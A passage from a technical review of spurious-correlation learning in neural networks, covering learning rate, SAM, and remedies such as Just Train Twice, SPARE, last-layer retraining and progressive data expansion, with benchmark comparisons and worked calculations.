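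On a parity task with q = 0.9, the accuracy of a fully connected network rose from 55.3% to 85.7% as the learning rate increased from 0.01 to 0.75. On Colored MNIST, accuracy differed by about 23 percentage points between the best and worst learning rates for a ResNet-18, but by only 3 or 4 points for a fully connected network. Training for longer after reaching 100% accuracy changed little.

Part of Adam's advantage over SGD on Domino images may come from the low learning rate used for SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues trained their Domino networks with SGD at an initial learning rate of 0.001. On a ten-class version of that dataset, Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-18 improved from 26.2% to 47.5% over a range of learning rates that started at 0.001.

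Barsbey and colleagues accept that networks learn simple spurious features first whatever the learning rate. They argue that a high rate then makes the outputs grow quickly, so the network makes confident errors on minority examples, which dominate the loss and disrupt the spurious neurons.

In the equilibrium calculation with q = 0.9, very small steps bring the spurious margin to 2.20, where the two groups carry equal loss weight. If a large step overshoots to a margin of 4, the minority's share of the total loss weight rises from 50% to 86%. However, the average loss weight falls from 0.18 to 0.11, so core neurons do not receive a larger gradient. The push against the spurious feature does increase, from zero to about 0.08 (own calculation). Overshooting would therefore help mainly by breaking up spurious neurons.

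Some evidence fits this account. In a ResNet-18 trained at a high learning rate, nearly all units that favoured the core feature early on still favoured it at the end, while units that favoured the spurious feature often changed. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, rarely saw spurious neurons change in their Boolean networks. Across datasets, networks in which minority examples at some point made up a larger share of the loss also had higher final accuracy, but this correlation does not establish the cause.

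### Sharpness-aware minimization

A related method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights, which steers training away from sharply curved minima. Near a minimum with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only if λ is below 2/η. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) gives a simplified analysis in which SAM is stable only if λ + cλ² is below 2/η, where c measures SAM's strength. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.1, this lowers the largest stable curvature from 20 to 10 (own calculation).

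Chang and Khanna apply the analysis to two-layer ReLU networks whose label is the product of two input coordinates. They compare equally flat solutions that all classify the data correctly but use different numbers of coordinates. Their bounds suggest that solutions using fewer coordinates are more stable under SGD, and that SAM strengthens this preference.

The theorems do not show which feature a network learns first, because they apply only near a finished solution and the data contain no spurious feature. They might imply that a network memorising its minority examples is less stable than one using the core feature for all of them. But at q = 1, the same preference for simple solutions could favour the spurious feature (own deductions).

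The experimental evidence on SAM is similarly mixed. Barsbey and colleagues tested adaptive SAM on a ResNet-18. At its best setting, adaptive SAM nearly matched a high learning rate on Colored MNIST (91.0% against 92.2%) but did much worse on the ten-class Domino images (34.1% against 47.5%).

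## What the theory says about methods for reducing spurious reliance

Changing the optimizer affects spurious reliance only as a side effect. Other methods target it directly, by finding the minority examples and giving them more weight, by retraining the output layer, or by balancing the groups at the start of training. Each method relies on an assumption about how networks learn, and the analyses help show when that assumption holds.

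### Finding the minority group with an early network

Labeling every training example with its group is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes a method that needs group labels only for a small validation set. It trains one network in the ordinary way, usually for a short time, and then trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong.

This works as intended if the first network's mistakes are mostly minority examples. A network that predicts from the spurious feature alone gets every minority example wrong and every majority example right. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, giving the mistakes nine times the weight would balance the groups. A factor of 20 would lower the effective q to 0.31, so the spurious feature would predict the wrong label more often than the right one (own calculation). The extra weight therefore needs tuning even when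 the first network's mistakes are exactly the minority examples.

Qiu and colleagues measured how well such methods find the minority using the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both the flagged set and the true minority, divided by the number in either set. If the first network misclassifies 70 of the 100 minority examples and 90 of the 900 majority examples, the score is 70/190 ≈ 0.37. Even if it misclassifies every minority example, the score exceeds 0.5 only if it misclassifies fewer than one in nine majority examples (own calculations).

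On parity data, and on common benchmarks with a very simple spurious feature, the early networks identified the minority well. On two harder datasets discussed earlier, the staircase task of degrees 10 and 14 and the Domino task with cats and dogs, Jaccard scores were below 0.5 at every epoch. Qiu and colleagues then trained second networks using the best groups found at any epoch, which a user could not have identified without group labels. Worst-group accuracy was still only 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the Domino data.

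The staircase result occurs because the stages of learning overlap. In this task, the first coordinate of each feature has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label, so a network early in training uses both features, and its mistakes do not distinguish minority examples from the rest.

Upweighting these mistakes can also harm core learning. For simplicity, suppose the early network has learned only the first coordinate of the core feature, which agrees with the label on about 60% of examples, so the network misclassifies the other 40%. Giving those examples about 1.5 times the weight removes the coordinate's correlation with the label, and a larger factor reverses it. The second network then loses the easy first step from which it would have learned the rest of the staircase (own calculation).

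### When to stop the first network

At the start of training, a network gets about half of each group wrong, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.09 between the misclassified examples and the minority group at q = 0.9 (own calculation). LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that their XOR analysis gives a minimum time to wait. In the first phase of training, the spurious weights outgrow all the others, and by the end of it the predicted label follows the spurious feature on almost every input. This phase takes on the order of log(log(d))/η steps, even when the minority fraction stays constant as d grows.

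The proof shows that saving the network at the end of this phase is late enough, but it leaves open whether saving it earlier would also work. The phase length is therefore better read as a sufficient waiting time than as a minimum (own deduction).

Training must also stop before the network learns the core feature, because after that its mistakes no longer identify the minority. For d = 100, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first phase lasts about 35 steps with the unspecified constants set to 1, and the crossing comes at about step 620 in the reduced model of the previous sections (own calculations). The range of useful stopping times is therefore wide. For staircases, there may be no such range.

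### Clustering outputs instead of counting mistakes

SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, looks for differences between outputs rather than for mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Train a network for the first few epochs, often one or two.
2. Within each class, group the examples into clusters with similar network outputs. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are, the silhouette score, determines their number.
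3. Train a network on batches that draw examples from small clusters more often, in the simplest case with probability proportional to 1/(cluster size).

In a class of 475 majority and 25 minority examples, this sampling draws from each group half the time if the clusters match the groups. If a tenth of the majority ends up in the small cluster, the minority makes up only 17% of the draws, so q is 0.83 instead of 0.5. Compared with q = 0.95, that would still triple the core gradient that remains after the network fits the spurious feature (own calculation).

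In the linear phase, clustering needs weaker conditions than *Just Train Twice*. Suppose q = 0.95 and the spurious vector is 0.8 times as long as the core vector. The outputs for majority and minority waterbirds then grow in the ratio 0.79 to 0.21. Both have the correct sign, so without noise the network makes no mistakes for *Just Train Twice* to use. Clustering can still separate the two groups if their outputs differ by more than the noise (own calculation).

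SPARE's separation theorem assumes that each spurious feature is a fixed vector, but a staircase is not one. During the linear phase, the network learns little of the degree-10 staircase except its first coordinate, which agrees with the full feature on about 62% of inputs. Splitting each class by that coordinate would give a Jaccard score of only 0.14 at q = 0.9 (own calculation). Splitting at a later epoch can give a higher score, but in tests by Qiu and colleagues, SPARE's score also stayed below 0.5 on the two hard datasets.

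On Waterbirds, SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 83.1% for *Just Train Twice*. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to SPARE's more accurate groups. When they combined these groups with the upweighting from *Just Train Twice*, they got 86.2%. Better groups would therefore account for about 3 of the 8.5 points, although a difference that small is within the variation between runs. SPARE's different sampling would account for the rest.

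The advantage was larger on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a second object are spurious. SPARE scored 76.9% on the worst group, and *Just Train Twice* scored 55.8%. With *Just Train Twice*, reducing reliance on one spurious feature tended to increase reliance on the other. Yang and colleagues explain that the method flags too few minority examples and then has to weight them heavily, which strengthens any other correlation among them.

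They also applied SPARE to photographs without known spurious features, and found that a network had linked green leaves with insects. The useful clusters appeared at epoch 8, later than in the benchmark tests, which used pre-trained networks. Training on the inferred groups raised accuracy on a minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the accuracies reported for this group are consistent with a test set of 26 images, which would make the gain three images (own inference).

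### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced another method, deep feature reweighting, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). After ordinary training, the user freezes every layer except the last and fits new output weights on group-balanced data, typically by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) describes the method as assuming that the network has learned core features that work for every group, but that its last layer gives the spurious features too much weight.

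Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing average output weights before and after retraining in their Boolean networks.

| Last layer | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Ratio | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Retrained on the original biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
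| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

Retraining on balanced data almost eliminates the spurious neurons' contribution to the output. The exact ratios are unreliable because, in the parity case, a weight rounded to 0.01 is consistent with a ratio anywhere from 38 to 114 (own calculation).

The formula for the best spurious margin predicts this result. At q = 0.5, the best spurious margin is zero for any core margin, so any use of the spurious feature increases the loss. At q = 0.9, it is at least 1.10, which fits the middle row of the table, where the spurious weights shrink but do not vanish.

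The same formula helps explain why Qiu and colleagues saw the largest gains early in training. If q = 0.9 and the core margin has reached only 0.5, the best spurious margin is about 1.84, so the network misclassifies every minority example, with a margin of −1.34. Removing the spurious part leaves a margin of 0.5 on both groups, so every prediction is correct. Once the core margin exceeds 1.42, the network classifies the minority correctly even without retraining (own calculations).

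A few minority examples in the retraining data can make a large difference. When the core margin is zero, lowering q from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the best spurious margin from 4.60 to 2.20, and lowering q further to 0.5 reduces it to zero. Qiu and colleagues also found that the first small amount of balanced data helped most.

### When retraining cannot work

These calculations assume that the hidden layer already contains the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar see the separate core neurons in their simulations as support for this assumption when the minority fraction is constant. But no theorem guarantees that such neurons appear, and the main theorem in their paper describes a case where they don't.

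In that case, q approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, and every neuron's spurious weight dominates. Each neuron is active on nearly all typical inputs with b = +1 and inactive on nearly all those with b = −1, or the reverse. Where a neuron is active, its output is linear in x because the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Any new last layer therefore computes a function that is nearly linear within each half of the data. A linear function has no correlation with XOR, so logistic regression on balanced data would do no better than chance (own deduction). Retraining would fail however many balanced examples the user has, because the hidden layer lacks the necessary information.

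Too little training should have a similar effect, because retraining can do little until the core neurons form. This should be especially true at high q, where core learning is slowest.

A small network may have too few core neurons, although retraining can partly compensate. The ideal XOR network needs neurons in four directions, but two opposite neurons are enough if the output includes a constant, which logistic regression usually adds. For example, the outputs of neurons along (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to |x₁ − x₂|, which is 2 when the coordinates differ and 0 when they match, so subtracting 1 gives the right sign. Six core neurons with directions drawn at random from the four include an opposite pair 94% of the time and cover all four directions 38% of the time. With two core neurons, the chance of an opposite pair is 25% (own calculations).

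On Qiu and colleagues' hard datasets, retraining helped but did not undo the damage.

| Core correlation | Staircase | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a spurious correlation | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Trained with it | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| After retraining the last layer on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Retraining closed about 30% of the gap on the staircase data and 54% on the Domino data (own calculation). The remaining gap is probably due to core features that the hidden layer had not learned. Retraining worked better after Adam than after SGD in Vasudeva and colleagues' Domino experiment, so the result also depends on how the hidden layer was trained.

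### Balancing the groups at the start

If the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training, starting with balanced data should prevent this. Deng and colleagues state in Lemma 3.1 that when the data are balanced (q = 0.5), the two groups' effects cancel, so the gradient along the spurious direction is zero from the beginning of training.

The proof covers only the first steps, when all loss weights are still similar, but the cancellation should last longer. If the spurious part of the output becomes slightly positive, the majority's loss weights fall and the minority's rise, which pushes the spurious part back down. If it becomes slightly negative, the reverse happens (own deduction). Meanwhile, the core feature receives its full gradient.

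LaBonte and Muthukumar similarly suggest that balancing the groups slows early spurious growth in their model, because this growth is proportional to ½ − ε and balancing raises ε, the minority share. Balancing only the classes does not always raise it. If 20% of a small class and 1% of a large one are minority examples, weighting the classes equally raises the overall minority share, but if the share is 5% in both classes, it stays at 5% (own calculation). This may be why class balancing helps on some datasets and not on others. In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that class balancing accounted for all of a significant gain in some cases.

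Progressive data expansion, a method from Deng and colleagues, requires group labels for the whole training set. It first trains on a small balanced set, which contains as many examples from each group as the smallest group has. It then adds a few of the remaining examples at a time and continues training. On Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so the balanced set contains 224 of the 4,795 training images.

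### Does momentum protect the core feature?

Adding the remaining data brings the spurious correlation back. Deng and colleagues argue that momentum protects the core feature at this stage. Gradient descent with momentum moves the weights along a running average,

new average = γ · (old average) + (1 − γ) · (current gradient),

where γ is here the momentum coefficient. After the balanced stage, this average points towards the core feature, which should keep the core weights growing when new data arrive. The argument comes from earlier work on momentum by Jelassi and Li, and Deng and colleagues do not prove it for data with a spurious feature.

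The synthetic experiment tests the parts of the method separately, with q = 0.98 and a spurious feature five times as strong as the core one. The last column is the difference between overall and worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 97.71 points |
| Balanced start, then all data at once, momentum reset | 67.69% | 31.18 points |
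| Balanced start, then all data at once | 74.24% | 24.76 points |
| Balanced start, then gradual expansion, momentum reset | 92.51% | 2.29 points |
| Full method | 93.01% | 0.03 points |

The balanced start and the gradual expansion account for nearly all of the improvement. With gradual expansion, resetting the momentum lowered worst-group accuracy by only half a point. This is unsurprising, because with γ = 0.9 a past gradient loses half its influence in about seven steps and 99.5% of it in 50 (own calculation). On Waterbirds, however, Deng and colleagues report that performance fell quickly after a reset.

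The loss weights are a simpler explanation for the lasting benefit. If the network reaches a core margin of 4 on the balanced data, the smaller loss weights make the spurious feature grow about 28 times more slowly when the other data arrive. Even if the spurious feature later reached its best margin, the minority predictions would stay correct at q = 0.98 as long as the core margin was above 2.29 (own calculations, ignoring noise). If this explanation is right, the balanced stage has to last long enough for the network to become confident in the core feature.

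### How much of the gain comes from balanced data

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 70.0% with ordinary training, 86.0% after the balanced stage and 90.3% with the full method. About four fifths of the gain therefore came before the expansion.

The selected networks had also trained on little unbalanced data. The balanced stage made 140 passes over 224 images, equivalent to about 6.5 passes over the full training set. The best network appeared after the equivalent of 8.9 full passes on average. The method trained for 10 passes after each addition of 10 images, so it had made only four or five additions by then. The network had therefore trained on roughly 270 different images, of which at most about 60% belonged to the majority (own calculation). The Waterbirds result is thus weak evidence that the method can work at the original q of 0.95.

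Deng and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 for the expansion. When they kept it at 0.01, worst-group accuracy ended at 85.4%, no better than after the balanced stage alone. A low learning rate after the balanced stage may matter as much as adding data gradually.

### Benchmark scores from 2023 and 2024

The table gives worst-group accuracies from the papers on progressive data expansion (2023) and SPARE (2024), so it shows how these methods compared at the time. Deng and colleagues took their scores for *Just Train Twice* and last-layer retraining from earlier papers.

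| Method | Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues | Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues | CelebA, Deng and colleagues | CelebA, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.0% | 62.6% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 81.5% |
| SPARE | – | 91.6% | – | 90.3% |
| Last layer retrained on training data | 90.2% | 90.4% | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| Last layer retrained on validation data | 92.9% | – | 88.3% | – |
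| Progressive data expansion | 90.3% | – | 91.0% | – |

The Waterbirds score for ordinary training differs by 7 points between the two papers, which is more than the gap between most of the remedies. The remedies also use different information. The one with the highest Waterbirds score, last-layer retraining on validation data, fits weights to examples that the others use only to choose settings.

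All these networks started from pre-trained weights, which probably already contained useful core features. Last-layer retraining benefits directly from such features, so its high scores do not show that ordinary training on Waterbirds would produce those features from random weights.

Better scores do not show that a method works for the intended reason either. Qiu and colleagues found that the methods for identifying minority examples did so poorly on every real dataset they tested, including CivilComments. Yet Deng and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% for *Just Train Twice* on that dataset, 11 points above ordinary training. Upweighting hard examples, or changing the balance between classes, may help even when most of the flagged examples are not from the minority.
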